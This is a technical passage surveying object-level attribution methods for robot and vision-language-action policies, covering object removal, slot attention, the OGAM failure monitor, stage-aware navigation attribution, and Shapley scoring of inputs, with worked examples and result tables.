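A large object's higher total sometimes reflects a greater influence on speed. If the scores in the table were plain gradients, in metres per second per metre, their sum would give the change in speed per metre of added distance. Moving the wall back so that all five of its readings grew by ten centimetres would raise the speed by about 0.15 m/s, while the same change to the chair's two readings would raise it by 0.09 m/s. This holds only for gradients that keep their signs and original scale, because a sum of rescaled absolute values doesn't predict any change in speed.

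The mean removes the effect of size but gives a low score to an object when only a small part of it matters. If a cabinet covers 40 patches, and the two with the handle score 0.9 while the other 38 score 0.02, its mean is 0.064. A cup whose four patches all score 0.1 would rank above the cabinet, even if the robot is reaching for the handle. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, divides the mean score inside a box around the object by the highest score anywhere in the image. Using a box dilutes the mean further because the box also includes background, and the box around a broom lying diagonally on the floor contains mostly floor.

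The maximum would pick out the handle, but it depends on a single ray or patch, so noisy scores affect it strongly. A large object also has more patches in which a high value can occur by chance, so the maximum favours large objects too, though less than the sum does. The maximum seems a reasonable choice for a robot that has to avoid obstacles, because one close edge can be enough to make the robot brake. An explanation that ranks objects should include the rule used to produce the ranking.

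### Losing the sign and the scale

Without the signs, an outline doesn't show whether an object slows the robot down or speeds it up. If a cart approaches from behind and the policy speeds up to get out of its way, the cart gets a white outline just like the box in front.

De Heuvel and colleagues argue that the size of a score matters far more than its sign. This is reasonable for their policy, because an outlined object nearly always slowed the robot. It may not hold for another policy, so a program that applies the same steps to one should check the signs first. The signs would be easy to keep, for instance by using two colours of outline.

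Rescaling at every time step makes weak and strong influence look alike, and it can also change an object's outline when its influence stays the same. Suppose the box has a gradient of 0.40, a stool has 0.10, and the smallest gradient is zero, so the stool scores 0.25. A few seconds later the robot has passed the box, and the stool, still at 0.10, now has the largest gradient. Its score rises to 1 and its outline becomes four times as thick. A viewer would naturally conclude that the robot has started to react to the stool.

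Darwish and colleagues' scores have a similar problem. Their patch scores always add up to one, so they show how influence is divided but not how much there is. One solution is to divide by a constant instead, such as the largest gradient in a set of recorded runs. The outlines would then be faint whenever the policy hardly responds to anything, which would be accurate, but small differences between objects would be harder to see.

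### Painting the object out

Removing the object avoids both the choice of an aggregation rule and the loss of the sign. The idea comes from video games. Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to explain the moves of networks that play Atari games. A heat map of pixels showed them a vague region of the screen but not which objects mattered. They could not see how to take a derivative with respect to a whole object, so they painted each object over with the background colour and ran the network again. They called the result an object saliency map. The score of object $o$ is

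$$w_o = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

where $s$ is the original screen, $s_o$ is the screen without the object, and $Q$ is the network's estimate of the future reward after action $a$. A positive score means that the object raises the expected reward, and Li and colleagues call it a "good" object. A negative score marks a "bad" one.

Li and colleagues tried this on Ms. Pacman, in which the player eats beans in a maze and avoids ghosts. They compared an ordinary network with one that also received the positions of the objects as extra image channels. Across 1,000 game states, the two networks chose the same move 98% of the time, so they looked at the remaining 2%. In one of these states, a ghost was just to the left of the player. The ordinary network moved left, towards the ghost, and its object saliency map highlighted a bean on the far side of the ghost but not the ghost. The other network moved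 right, and its map did highlight the ghost. The maps fit the moves well, but these are selected examples, so they don't show how often a map would correctly explain a move.

The score measures expected reward, which is not quite the same as influence on the move. Suppose a ghost lowers the estimate for moving left from 15 to 10 and the estimate for moving right from 17 to 12. The ghost scores −5, which looks important, but the network moves right whether the ghost is there or not. For a robot, it makes more sense to measure the action itself:

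$$w_o = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus o})$$

Here $x_{\setminus o}$ is the input without the object. If the lidar robot drives at 0.3 m/s with the box and would drive at 0.8 m/s without it, the box's score is −0.5 m/s. The score has a unit and a sign, and it applies to the whole box, however many rays hit it.

Scoring the objects takes few runs of the network. Li and colleagues count two per object, but the run on the original screen is the same for every object, so $k$ objects need only $k + 1$ runs. Ten objects would take 11 runs, compared with about 100 for an ISS map. Editing the images takes additional time.

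Editing objects out of a scene is difficult outside video games. On an Atari screen the background is often a single colour, so painting over an object leaves no trace. In a camera image, painting over a cup leaves an unnatural flat grey patch, and the policy may react to it. Newer programs fill the gap with a plausible background. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) compares three of these programs on road scenes, using people's ratings of how realistic the edited images look. One of them, ObjectClear, can also remove an object's shadow, reflections and glare, which lie outside the object's mask. The study still excluded some scenes by hand, for example when the red glow of a removed car's tail lights was still visible. A policy that brakes in such a scene may be reacting to the glow, and the car would wrongly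 appear to have no influence.

A second control is to hide something else of the same size. The policy in *See like a Robot* (2026) receives a three-dimensional position for every pixel. In eight pick-and-place tasks, hiding the positions for the target object and the robot lowered the success rate. Moving the same mask to an irrelevant part of the image left success at 51.5%, and hiding an equal number of scattered pixels left it at 52.5%. This makes it unlikely that missing data alone caused the drop. The same control would help with object scores, because hiding an equally large piece of wall shows how much of the score comes from the editing.

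Removing an object from a lidar scan requires the distances the rays would have measured without it. A simulator can delete the object and cast the rays again. On a real robot, the distance to whatever is behind the object is unknown unless the robot has seen that area from another angle.

Removal also misses objects when either one alone is enough to cause the action, as with the box and the stool earlier. If two boxes stand side by side and either would stop the robot, removing just one changes nothing, so both score zero and the stop goes unexplained. Removing both together would reveal their effect, but as with Shapley values, a crowded scene has too many possible groups to try them all.

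### Removing a whole class

One way to limit the number of groups is to remove all objects of the same kind at once. Bissessur, Panagiotaki and De Martini (2025), in *Introspection in Learned Semantic Scene Graph Localisation*, did this for a network that locates a robot. The network's input is a scene graph, which links places to each other and to the objects visible from them. The graph describes a simulated office with about 1,300 places and 110 objects (35 computers, 28 chairs, 15 trash cans, 13 plants, 11 couches and 8 paintings). The network receives only the class of each object and has to match a place with the same place on a map.

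For each class, Bissessur and colleagues removed every instance and measured how much worse the network became at separating correct matches from incorrect ones. They then divided the drop by the frequency of the class. Trash cans scored highest and couches second in all three runs, while chairs and computers had little effect. This partly contradicted their prediction that the network would rely less on objects that people move around, such as chairs and trash cans. They had shifted these objects during training.

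They also ranked the classes by how much removing each one changed the scores that four attribution methods gave to the objects. The methods agreed only roughly. Paintings ranked last with plain gradients in every run, but second with Shapley values in two of the three runs. With Shapley values, computers ranked fourth or fifth in the first two runs and first in the third. Attention weights gave the same order in every run, with couches first and computers last.

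Bissessur and colleagues conclude that the network tends to give less weight to common objects, much as a search engine gives less weight to the word "the". This is plausible, because you can learn little about where you are in an office from seeing a computer. However, dividing each class's score by its frequency could produce part of the pattern by itself. For example, if removing all 35 computers lowered the performance measure by 0.14 and removing all 8 paintings lowered it by 0.04, each computer would account for 0.004 and each painting for 0.005. Paintings would then rank higher, even though removing the computers would lower performance far more. The score per object measures the importance of one typical instance and the total measures the importance of the class, and both are useful.

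The study also covers only one simulated office, and its class scores explain a network whose first suggestion was a correct match only about 18% of the time. The scores describe which kinds of objects matter on average, so they can't explain a single decision.

### Bad masks, background and objects without names

Ray casting, mask projection and removal all require a list of the objects in the scene and their outlines. A simulator already has both, and they are exact. On a real robot, another network has to supply them, and its errors affect the object scores. Even in simple games, Li and colleagues' detector, which compared the screen with hand-made pictures of each object, missed 4% to 12% of the objects, depending on the game. It never reported an object that wasn't there. A missed object gets no score, and the map doesn't show that it is missing.

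Darwish and colleagues tested modern tools on simulated kitchen scenes, where they could compare the results with perfect masks. Grounding DINO found nine kinds of objects from text prompts, and SAM 2 outlined them and tracked them through the video. The masks were mostly good. Even when they caused the monitor to miss a failure, their overlap with the perfect masks was between 0.85 and 0.99, where 1 is a complete match. But the images were only 256 pixels wide, and at that resolution the tools could not separate a cabinet from its three drawers, so all four received a single score. If the instruction is to open the middle drawer, that score cannot show whether the policy responded to that drawer or another part of the cabinet.

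SAM 2's mask for the gripper also spread into the arm. Darwish and colleagues used the simulator's gripper mask for their main comparison, reasoning that a real robot can work out where its gripper is from its joint angles. When SAM 2 outlined the gripper as well, their monitor caught 84% of failed runs for one of the four policies, down from 92%.

Another question is how to treat the score that falls on no object, since a sum over a large area can easily outweigh everything else. *DOCK* (2026) shows this for a different quantity, the difference between the features of two images, which it divides among regions by the fraction of each patch that they cover, as in mask projection. The background accounted for 64.12% of the total, the robot for 33.09%, and the object that the robot was supposed to move for 2.80%. Attribution scores can show a similar pattern. *STAR* reports that the gradients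 of an unmodified VLA policy were often weak on the object of the task or scattered over the robot and the background.

Darwish and colleagues leave the background's score implicit, as whatever remains after the objects have received their shares. An explanation that omits the background can be badly misleading. If the cup scores 0.02, the plate 0.01 and the background 0.97, the cup scores twice as high as the plate, but it would be false to say that the robot mainly responded to the cup. Listing the background as a separate entry prevents this mistake. The background may also be the correct explanation, for instance when a policy has learned to find its target from the edge of the table.

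Objects without names are harder to notice. The search in Darwish and colleagues' test covered nine kinds of objects and only the first frame of each video, so it would miss any other kind of object, or a hand that reached into the scene later. A missed object's score goes to the background or to whichever mask overlaps it. In the earlier example of the person and the half-hidden coat stand, a detector that can recognize people but not coat stands would leave the person as the only possible explanation. Some segmentation programs outline everything in an image without naming it. These would at least allow a less satisfying but true explanation that refers to "an unidentified object on the left".

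### Policies that start from objects

Another approach is to build the policy so that it receives objects instead of patches. The most common technique is slot attention. The network has a small number of slots, each a list of numbers. In each of several rounds, it computes how strongly each slot is connected to each image patch. For every patch, the connections to all the slots add up to one, so a patch that belongs strongly to one slot contributes little to the others. Each slot then becomes a weighted average of its patches. After the last round, the slots tend to represent different parts of the scene, even without labelled objects. The policy receives about ten slots instead of hundreds of patches, and an attribution method can score each slot directly.

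Chapin, Dellandrea and colleagues (2025) found in *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* that grouping image features into slots also helps the robot. In five real tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl, their best slot-based policy succeeded in 36 of 50 attempts, and the best policy without slots succeeded in 25. The benefit seems to come from the grouping. In *More Structure, Not More Capacity*, Li, Chapin and colleagues (2026) report 55.0% success with slots on a simulated cube-picking task and 32.6% with one summary of the whole image. A grid with 16 times as many tokens did no better than the summary. But a higher success rate doesn't show that the slots correspond to the objects people see.

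Slots sometimes match the objects a person would name. For the instruction "put the bowl on the stove", *SlotVLA* (2025) shows one slot on the gripper, one on the bowl and one on the stove, and they stay there as the robot moves. In Chapin and colleagues' results, some slots covered pieces of background with no clear meaning. In a hammering task with extra objects on the table, the slot for the hammer also included a brown box. A score for that slot would apply to the hammer and the box together, which no bystander would see as one object, and an explanation that called it the hammer would be wrong. Chapin and colleagues also suspect that their model has trouble separating very small objects, which may be why it did poorly at putting a small cube on a shelf.

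Good slots don't guarantee good scores either. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes a model that scores each slot's causal importance. In a game with monsters, the model correctly gave high scores to the player and the monsters, but it also gave a high score to an object in the background.

Slots also have no names, so a method still has to link each slot to a word such as "bowl". *STORM* (2026) takes the nouns from the instruction, adds "robot arm", and ties the slots to these words during training. This doesn't cover other objects, such as a child's hand on the table, which may be what people most want the explanation to include.

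The slots have no single correct division to learn, because people divide scenes differently depending on what they are doing. Someone moving furniture treats a drawer as part of the cabinet, while someone looking for a spoon treats it as a separate object. A slot that merges the drawers with the cabinet is therefore a valid division, but it is too coarse to explain why the robot pulled at the middle drawer.

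### Attention points that people can move

*GuidedAttention* (Murooka, Nakajo et al., 2026) avoids this problem by letting people choose the units. Before training, a person clicks the important points in the first frame of each demonstration, and a tracking program follows them through the rest of the video. When the task is to put a ring over a pole, the points are the lowest part of the ring and the base of the pole. The network learns to predict these points from the camera image and to compute the robot's movements from them. The user can see the predicted points when the robot runs and, before it starts, can correct a misplaced point by clicking the right one.

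Corrections helped most in unfamiliar conditions. Across three simulated tasks, the standard version succeeded in 83% of runs under familiar conditions, and corrections made almost no difference. With the objects in new positions and a cluttered pattern on the table, success rose from 34% without corrections to 68% with them. An ordinary policy of the same type reached 29%. Moving the points changed what the robot did, which is evidence that they affect its actions, whereas a heat map can't be used to control the robot in this way.

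However, a visible point may not contain everything the policy uses. In the standard version, the policy receives a longer list of numbers for each point, from which the network computes the two coordinates on the screen. The list can also carry other information about the image. Murooka and colleagues trained one version without a step that prepares the policy for corrected points. It succeeded in 81% of runs on its own, but in only 26% after a person had supplied correct points. This policy probably relied on information in the list that the coordinates alone could not restore. A user looking at the screen would have seen sensible points and had no reason to suspect this.

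Another version passes only the points' coordinates to the policy, so the points are a complete account of what it sees. In the simulated tasks, which use one camera and two points, the policy receives only four numbers from the image, plus the positions of its own joints. Without any corrections, this version succeeded in 84% of runs under familiar conditions, compared with 68% for the ordinary policy, and it was at least ten percentage points ahead in each of the unfamiliar conditions.

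The drawback is that the policy has no information about anything other than the chosen points. Murooka and colleagues acknowledge that a few hand-picked points may not be enough for more complex tasks, and that other objects can hide the points. If somebody put a vase between the ring and the pole, neither point would mark it. The arm might well knock the vase over, yet the explanation would be correct to leave it out, because the policy had no information about it.

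## Tracking relevant objects over time and against an instruction

To follow the instruction "put the bowl on the plate", a robot arm first has to find the bowl and later the plate. A high score for the plate makes sense while the arm is lowering the bowl, but a high score in the first second might mean that the robot is about to grab the plate. Scores for a single moment can't distinguish these cases, so an explanation has to account for how far the task has progressed.

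Navigation adds another complication because a VLN policy usually receives earlier camera images along with the current one. In *Explaining Navigation Decisions*, Yao, Ding and colleagues give the example instruction "walk past the pool table, then stop in front of the television". When the robot stops, the television may be out of view and appear only in a recent image, while older images still show the pool table. A program that scores only the current image would then miss the television. One that adds up scores from all the images might report that the robot stopped because of the pool table.

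### Four roles for the objects

Darwish and colleagues developed Object-Grounded Attention Monitoring (OGAM) to stop robot arms when a run is going wrong. It starts from the object scores described earlier, which are hard to compare across tasks, because one task involves a bowl and another a wine bottle. OGAM therefore groups them into four roles:

- **Named objects:** the sum of the scores of all objects in the instruction.
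- **Strongest competitor:** the highest score of any other object.
- **Remaining objects:** the sum of the scores of all the others.
- **Gripper:** the score of the robot's own gripper.

It then takes the square root of each number, so that one large score doesn't dominate the comparison.

Suppose that early in a successful run of "put the bowl on the plate", the bowl scores 0.30, the plate 0.06, the stove 0.09, a wine bottle 0.03, the cabinet 0.01, the gripper 0.16 and the background 0.35. The bowl and plate, which the instruction names, total 0.36. The stove is the strongest competitor at 0.09, the remaining objects total 0.04, and the gripper has 0.16. The square roots of these four values are 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. If the robot turned to the stove instead, the named objects might drop to 0.04 and the stove might rise to 0.36, which would change the square roots to 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4.

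Grouping object scores by role discards details that an explanation would need. A bowl at 0.30 and a plate at 0.06 have the same sum as a bowl at 0.06 and a plate at 0.30, so the sum doesn't show when the robot's attention moves from the bowl to the plate. The strongest competitor can also change from the stove to the wine bottle while the top competitor score stays the same. A program that has to explain the run should therefore keep the original object scores too.

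### Comparing runs at different speeds

OGAM compares each run with one successful run of the same task, the reference. Two successful runs can differ in speed, so comparing them second by second would penalise a robot for taking longer to grasp the bowl. OGAM uses dynamic time warping, which finds the cheapest way to match the samples of two sequences while keeping them in order:

$$D(i,j) = \lVert e_i - b_j \rVert_1 + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

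Here $e_i$ is the $i$-th sample of the current run and $b_j$ the $j$-th sample of the reference, with one sample every 0.2 seconds. The first term sums the absolute differences in the four roles. The minimum allows one sample to match several in the other run, so waiting does not in itself add to the total.

From these costs, OGAM computes two scores after $k$ samples, where $M$ is the length of the reference:

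$$\text{track}(k) = \min_{j \le M} \frac{D(k,j)}{k+j}, \qquad \text{comp}(k) = \min_{i \le k} \frac{D(i,M)}{i+M}$$

The on-track score is low if the run so far resembles some opening part of the reference. The completion score falls to zero once the run has gone through the whole reference sequence.

A reference with only two samples is enough to see the difference. Let the sample for reaching be (0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4), as above, and the sample for carrying (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5). They differ by 0.4. The sample for the stove, (0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4), differs by 0.7 from reaching and by 1.1 from carrying. Three short runs then have these scores after one, two and three samples:

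| Run | On-track score | Completion score |
|---|---|---|
| Slow but correct: reach, reach, carry | 0, 0, 0 | 0.13, 0.10, 0 |
| Stalled: reach, reach, reach | 0, 0, 0 | 0.13, 0.10, 0.08 |
| Wrong object: reach, stove, stove | 0, 0.23, 0.35 | 0.13, 0.13, 0.13 |

The on-track score quickly detects when the robot attends to the wrong object, but it does not detect a stalled robot, because waiting counts as a valid match. The completion score does detect the stall, but only once a successful run would have finished. That score then shrinks slightly as the stall continues, because the same cost is divided by a greater length.

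### When OGAM stops the robot

From each of its two scores, OGAM subtracts the average score that successful runs of the same task had at the same point in the run. It stops the robot if either result stays above a threshold for three seconds. It ignores the first two seconds because attention is still diffuse then, so the earliest possible stop is after five seconds.

The threshold is $q$ times the spread among successful runs. Darwish and colleagues choose $q$ using only successful runs. For each run, they compute the smallest $q$ that would have let it continue, then sort these values and pick one that lets about 95% of the runs continue.

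The OGAM experiments used four VLA policies in LIBERO-Goal, a simulated kitchen with ten tasks. Each policy received 130 paraphrased instructions and had 20 seconds per run. The last column of the table gives the results with masks predicted by Grounding DINO and SAM 2 instead of the simulator's exact masks.

| Policy | Failed runs stopped | Successful runs stopped | Median time of stop | Failed runs stopped, predicted masks |
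|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 (87%) | 3 of 63 (4.8%) | 10.3 s | 82% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 (87%) | 5 of 115 (4.3%) | 9.6 s | 87% |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 (96%) | 3 of 105 (2.9%) | 11.5 s | 92% |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 (100%) | 5 of 119 (4.2%) | 5.0 s | 100% |

The false stops, 3–5% of successful runs, result mostly from how the threshold is set. With 119 successful runs, the rule picks the 114th smallest value of $q$ as the threshold, which leaves five runs above it. Darwish and colleagues checked each successful run with a threshold fitted on the others, but they don't claim that the rate will stay below 5% in new runs. The share of failed runs that the rule stops is more informative, although 11 failures is a small sample for a claim of 100%.

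Predicted masks lowered the rate by at most five percentage points, but this comparison still used the exact mask for the gripper. With SAM 2's gripper mask, the rate for OpenVLA fell further, to 76%.

The comparison over time accounts for much of the success. When Darwish and colleagues instead judged each sample separately by its distance from successful runs, they caught only 44–57% of failures, depending on the policy. When they replaced time warping with a second-by-second comparison, the detection rate for UniVLA fell from 96% to 60%.

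It is less clear how much the object scores contribute. Darwish and colleagues applied the same alignment and stop rule to the robot's movements alone, without attention. This caught 72% of OpenVLA's failures, 80% of OpenVLA-OFT's and all of the other two policies' failures. OGAM was clearly better only for OpenVLA, since the difference for OpenVLA-OFT was a single run. The objects also started in the same positions every time, which made successful runs unusually similar. Those positions would vary on a real table, and Darwish and colleagues haven't yet tested OGAM on a physical robot.

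### What the monitor leaves unexplained

A stop means the scores no longer resemble those of a successful run, but it doesn't show why the policy failed. The robot may have gone to the plate because it misread the instruction. Or it may have knocked the bowl out of reach and then turned to the plate, in which case the change in attention resulted from the failure. Darwish and colleagues observed attention without changing it, so their experiment can't show which explanation is correct.

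Correct attention doesn't rule out failure either. In most of the failed runs that OGAM did not detect, the policy attended to the right object but the gripper missed it. Conversely, in some false stops, attention moved from the gripper to the target a second earlier than in the reference, but the run still succeeded.

Early object scores give some indication of where the arm will go. Darwish and colleagues gave OpenVLA 87 new instructions that recombined the verbs and objects of the kitchen tasks. It completed none of the 24 feasible ones, and in 43 of the 87 runs it performed or attempted a task from its training instead. In 23 runs, the arm engaged with the named object that best matched a training task. That object had a median early score of 0.26 in these runs and 0.06 in the others. But the object's mention in the instruction need not be why the arm engaged with it, because a mention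 of the plate could trigger a familiar movement with the bowl.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a further reason for caution in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*. They told π0.5 to put a can of alphabet soup in a basket, then changed the target to the salad dressing while the arm was moving. The policy followed the new instruction in 7 of 10 trials when the change came at step 8, but only once when it came at step 16. In 7 of the step-16 trials, it still delivered the soup.

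Li and colleagues then used two identical bowls to measure how much of the required change in movement followed a new instruction. For π0.5, this share was 93% at the start of the run and 1% at step 20, well before the gripper touched the bowl. Attention to the words of the instruction, however, stayed between 92% and 120% of its initial level. They attribute this to the training data, in which each demonstration has one fixed instruction. Once the arm is heading for a bowl, its position is enough to identify the task, so the policy can ignore the words without making more errors.

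This measurement used plain attention, and gradient-weighted attention might have fallen along with the policy's response. High scores for the named objects still can't show that the robot is following the instruction. The explanation "It is reaching for this bowl because you asked for it" could be true at the first step and false at the twentieth, even if the object scores are similar at both.

### Finding the stage of a route

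In a route instruction, the order of the words usually matches the order of the places, so the words a policy attends to can indicate how far the robot has got. Jeong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection*, found attention heads in NaVILA, a VLN policy for legged robots, that shift from the early words to the later ones as the images progress along the route. The attention loses this order when the robot leaves the route.

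Jeong and colleagues monitored three attention heads and detected 44.6% of runs that left the route in familiar buildings, with false alarms in 11.7% of normal runs. A simple check for whether the robot had stopped moving detected 24.5%, with 4.8% false alarms. The attention monitor tracks the robot's progress through the words of the instruction, but it doesn't score objects.

Yao and colleagues connect the words with places in the images. For each image that the policy receives, past or current, they compute a matrix $M_t$ with a row for every instruction word and a column for every image patch. Each entry is the gradient-weighted attention from the word to the patch. Adding up a row gives the total for one word. Dividing by the total for the whole image gives the word's share $p_t(i)$, and the average position of the words, weighted by these shares, is the stage estimate $\mu_t$:

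$$p_t(i) = \frac{\sum_j M_t(i,j)}{\sum_{i',j} M_t(i',j)}, \qquad \mu_t = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \frac{i-1}{L-1}\, p_t(i)$$

$L$ is the number of words, so the estimate runs from 0 for the first word to 1 for the last.

The instruction about the pool table has 12 words. "Table" is at position 0.36, "stop" at 0.55 and "television" at 1. If these words have 20%, 30% and 50% of the current image's total, the stage estimate is 0.74. Suppose one past image shows the television and has 90% of its total on "television" and 10% on "stop", so its estimate is 0.95. Another shows the pool table and has 80% on "table" and 20% on "walk", so its estimate is 0.29.

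Past images with a stage estimate close to the current one, $\mu_T$, receive more weight:

$$\gamma_t = \frac{e^{-|\mu_T - \mu_t|/0.25}}{\sum_{s<T} e^{-|\mu_T - \mu_s|/0.25}}$$

The television image gets a weight of about 0.7 and the pool table image about 0.3. The method then averages the words' shares in the past images with these weights and uses the average $\bar p_T(i)$ to adjust the current image's matrix:

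$$\tilde M_T(i,j) = M_T(i,j)\,\big[0.7 + 0.3\,\bar p_T(i)\big]$$

In the example, this lowers the scores for "television" by 11% and those for "table" by 23%. The adjustment is deliberately mild so that a newly visible object doesn't lose its score just because it is absent from the past images. The adjustment changes only the heat map of the current image, so that map can't highlight the television if it is no longer in view. A program then has to look for the television in the separate matrices of the past images.

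The stage estimate can mislead because it is an average. If half of the total attribution belongs to the first word and half to the last, the estimate is 0.5, although the policy may not be using the middle of the instruction. The estimate can also mislead when word order differs from route order, as in "stop at the television after passing the pool table".

### Filtering out isolated patches

After the adjustment, the method adds up each column to get one score $g(j)$ per patch. Some high scores are isolated noise. An ordinary smoothing filter would remove them, but it might also remove a small object that matters, such as a picture on a wall. Yao and colleagues therefore reduce the filter's effect where a patch and a word are closely connected:

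$$g^*(j) = g(j) - \big(1 - s(j)\big)\,\big[g(j) - \mathcal{D}(g)(j)\big]_+$$

$\mathcal{D}(g)$ is the filtered map. The connection $s(j)$ is high if most of the patch's score comes from one word and most of that word's score falls on this patch. It is the geometric mean of these two shares for the best-connected word. Suppose a patch scores 0.10 and the filter would reduce it to 0.02. The patch keeps a score of 0.084 if its connection is 0.8, but only 0.028 if its connection is 0.1.

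This protects an object that covers one or two patches better than one that covers many. If a word's score is spread evenly over ten patches, none of them can have a connection above 0.32. A noisy patch can also be kept if most of one word's score happens to fall on it.

### Whether past images affect the move

Matching a past image to the current stage doesn't show that the policy is using it. The shares $p_t(i)$ add up to one for every image, so a past image with almost no influence on the move can get as much weight as an influential one.

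VLN policies react to their past images, but in different ways. Makowski and colleagues blurred more and more of these images, starting with the oldest. CorrectNav and DualVLN became more sensitive as the route went on and as more images were blurred, which suggests that they use images from the whole route. NaVILA and AwareVLN depended more on recent images. *ReInsVLN* (2026) reports that navigation policies don't always use the available past information effectively.

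*MOON* (2026) tests the effect of past images by deleting them and letting the robot continue from the same place. Across four policies, including NaVILA, deletion lowered the success rate from 76.0% to 48.3% when the robot was on its route, but raised it from 13.7% to 28.6% when the robot had just strayed more than two metres from the route. The past images made the robots carry on when they should have turned. After a forward step that took them off the route, the policies continued without turning 48% of the time with the images and 11% without them. A program that knew the shortest path did so only 2% of the time.

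Ten or more steps after the deviation, the content of the past images mattered surprisingly little. Swapping them for images from a different scene changed the success rate by less than one percentage point, while deleting them doubled it. If a lost robot keeps walking straight, an explanation that names a sofa in an earlier image may therefore be wrong, even if the sofa has a high attribution score. The robot may have kept straight because the policy had a long history of images, regardless of what they showed.

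### Results against stronger and weaker baselines

Yao and colleagues tested their method on NaVILA with two sets of route instructions, R2R and RxR. To measure how much the highlighted regions affected the chosen move, they hid those regions and recorded how much the move's log-likelihood fell, minus the average fall when they hid random regions. They measured precision by how much of the highlighted area belonged to kinds of objects relevant to the instruction. Higher is better on both measures.

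| Method | Effect on move, R2R | Precision, R2R | Effect on move, RxR | Precision, RxR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage-aware attribution | 31.98% | 43.70% | 28.46% | 42.41% |
| Grad-CAM | 17.66% | 35.91% | 27.83% | 28.62% |
| DEX-AR | 14.54% | 9.12% | 21.13% | 7.04% |
| TAM | 14.92% | 7.13% | 23.32% | 6.24% |

Yao and colleagues emphasise the gain of about 35 percentage points in precision, on both sets, over DEX-AR, a recent method for models that generate text. But Grad-CAM, a much older method developed for image classifiers, is the stronger baseline on every measure. The gain in precision over Grad-CAM is 7.8 points on R2R and 13.8 on RxR. The effect on the move is clearly larger than Grad-CAM's on R2R but differs by only 0.6 points on RxR. For two other policies, NaVid and StereoNav, they report only the gains over DEX-AR, so it is unclear whether the method beats Grad-CAM there.

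### Whether the precision score is circular

The spatial filter protects patches closely connected to instruction words, and the precision score is higher when the method highlights objects relevant to the instruction. The method could therefore score well whether or not these objects influenced the move.

The filter itself accounts for little of the precision on R2R, which was already 41.80% without the filter or the adjustment for past images. The filter alone raised it to 41.93%, the adjustment alone to 43.28%, and both together to 43.70%. The filter made more difference to the other measure, the effect on the move, which rose from 26.61% to 30.82%. That measure isn't based on overlap with the instruction, so the filter seems to have kept patches that the policy was using.

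The overlap could still be built in at an earlier step. The matrix contains only attention from instruction words to image patches, so the method favours patches connected to the instruction. This may partly explain why the unfiltered version already has higher precision than Grad-CAM. One could test this by computing the same scores from the attention of the predicted move instead of the instruction words and comparing the precision.

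The precision score also can't show that an explanation fits the current stage, because its target includes everything relevant to the whole instruction. If the robot is stopping at the television while the pool table is still in view, highlighting the pool table counts as correct. Makowski and colleagues' annotations, which mark the image regions that matter for the next decision, would be a better target for checking whether an explanation fits the current stage.

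Yao and colleagues have separate evidence that their maps change with the stage. Their heat maps from different stages had an average similarity of 57.4%, compared with 96.8% for TAM. But random maps would also differ from stage to stage, so a low similarity doesn't show that the changes are correct. TAM is also a weak baseline, because Makowski and colleagues found that it locates objects such as doors and stairs well but produces diffuse maps for moves such as "move forward".

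The word scores may be more useful for finding possible causes of a failure. In one run, the robot was supposed to pass a stove on its way into the dining room but turned towards the stove instead. The method gave a high score to "stove" and a low one to "passing by", which suggests that the policy recognised the landmark but neglected the verb. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from one selected example. An experimenter could test it by emphasising or rewording "passing by" and checking whether the robot still turns. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) instead traces failures to a component such as perception, memory or planning.

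### Inputs that matter for the whole task

Even correct scores for every move would not show whether the task's success depended on an object, because an object can make the arm take a detour without affecting the outcome. IMPACT-VLA, the method by Kim and Park described earlier, addresses this by computing Shapley values from the success rate of whole runs. It scores the wrist camera, a second camera that views the scene, the state of the arm's joints and the instruction, rather than objects. Each input gets a separate score for each phase of the run. A new phase starts at the policy call nearest to an abrupt change in the robot's movements.

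Kim and Park applied the method to OpenVLA-OFT in 30 simulated tasks. In 25 of them, the most important input changed at least once between phases. In LIBERO-Object, the wrist camera was relatively important early and the scene camera towards the end. In LIBERO-Goal, the instruction mattered most in the early phases. This fits Li, Liu and colleagues' finding that policies stop responding to a changed instruction once the arm is moving.

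To check the scores, Kim and Park replaced the one to five highest-ranked inputs and measured the loss of success. IMPACT-VLA's ranking reached 0.810 on a summary score for this loss, compared with 0.670 for a ranking by the immediate change in the robot's action. The inputs that change the next movement most therefore aren't always the ones the task depends on. A much simpler ranking, which replaces one input at a time and reruns the task, reached 0.780, which was not clearly different statistically from IMPACT-VLA's score. IMPACT-VLA did better when the robot had only the highest-ranked inputs, although success was low with every method.

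The experiments also show that a later input can make up for the loss of an earlier one. In pairs with this overlap, the later input added 2.5 percentage points to the success rate when the earlier one was available and 8.2 when it was missing. Kim and Park chose these pairs because the later input mattered more without the earlier one, so only the size of the increase is informative. In new runs with 38 selected pairs, the increase averaged 6.6 points but varied more between pairs.

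The later input helped to save the task without returning the arm to its original path in 62.5% of cases in a subset of these overlapping pairs where the early loss had pushed the arm off course. An attribution score for one action therefore supports the claim that the wrist camera changed how the arm moved, but not the claim that the arm needed the camera.

The same approach could in principle score objects, for example by removing the bowl from a simulated scene during a single phase. Ten objects and four phases would give 40 players, one for each object in each phase, and 128 random orders would take 5,248 runs for one task. Kim and Park's results cover one policy in simulation, with phases taken from a single successful run of each task. A robot that solved the task in a different order would need different phases, and its scores might differ too.

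## Turning object scores into sentences

The simplest way to put object scores into words is a template, a sentence with gaps that a program fills from a table. Suppose the lidar robot is driving at 0.3 m/s in a room with four objects. The scores below are sums of plain gradients that keep their signs, so each one gives the change in forward speed per metre that the object moves away:

| Object | Distance | Direction | Score |
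|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 0.9 m | ahead | 0.42 |
| Box | 1.3 m | ahead, to the right | 0.15 |
| Wall | 2.1 m | left | −0.03 |
| Shelf | 1.8 m | behind | 0.00 |

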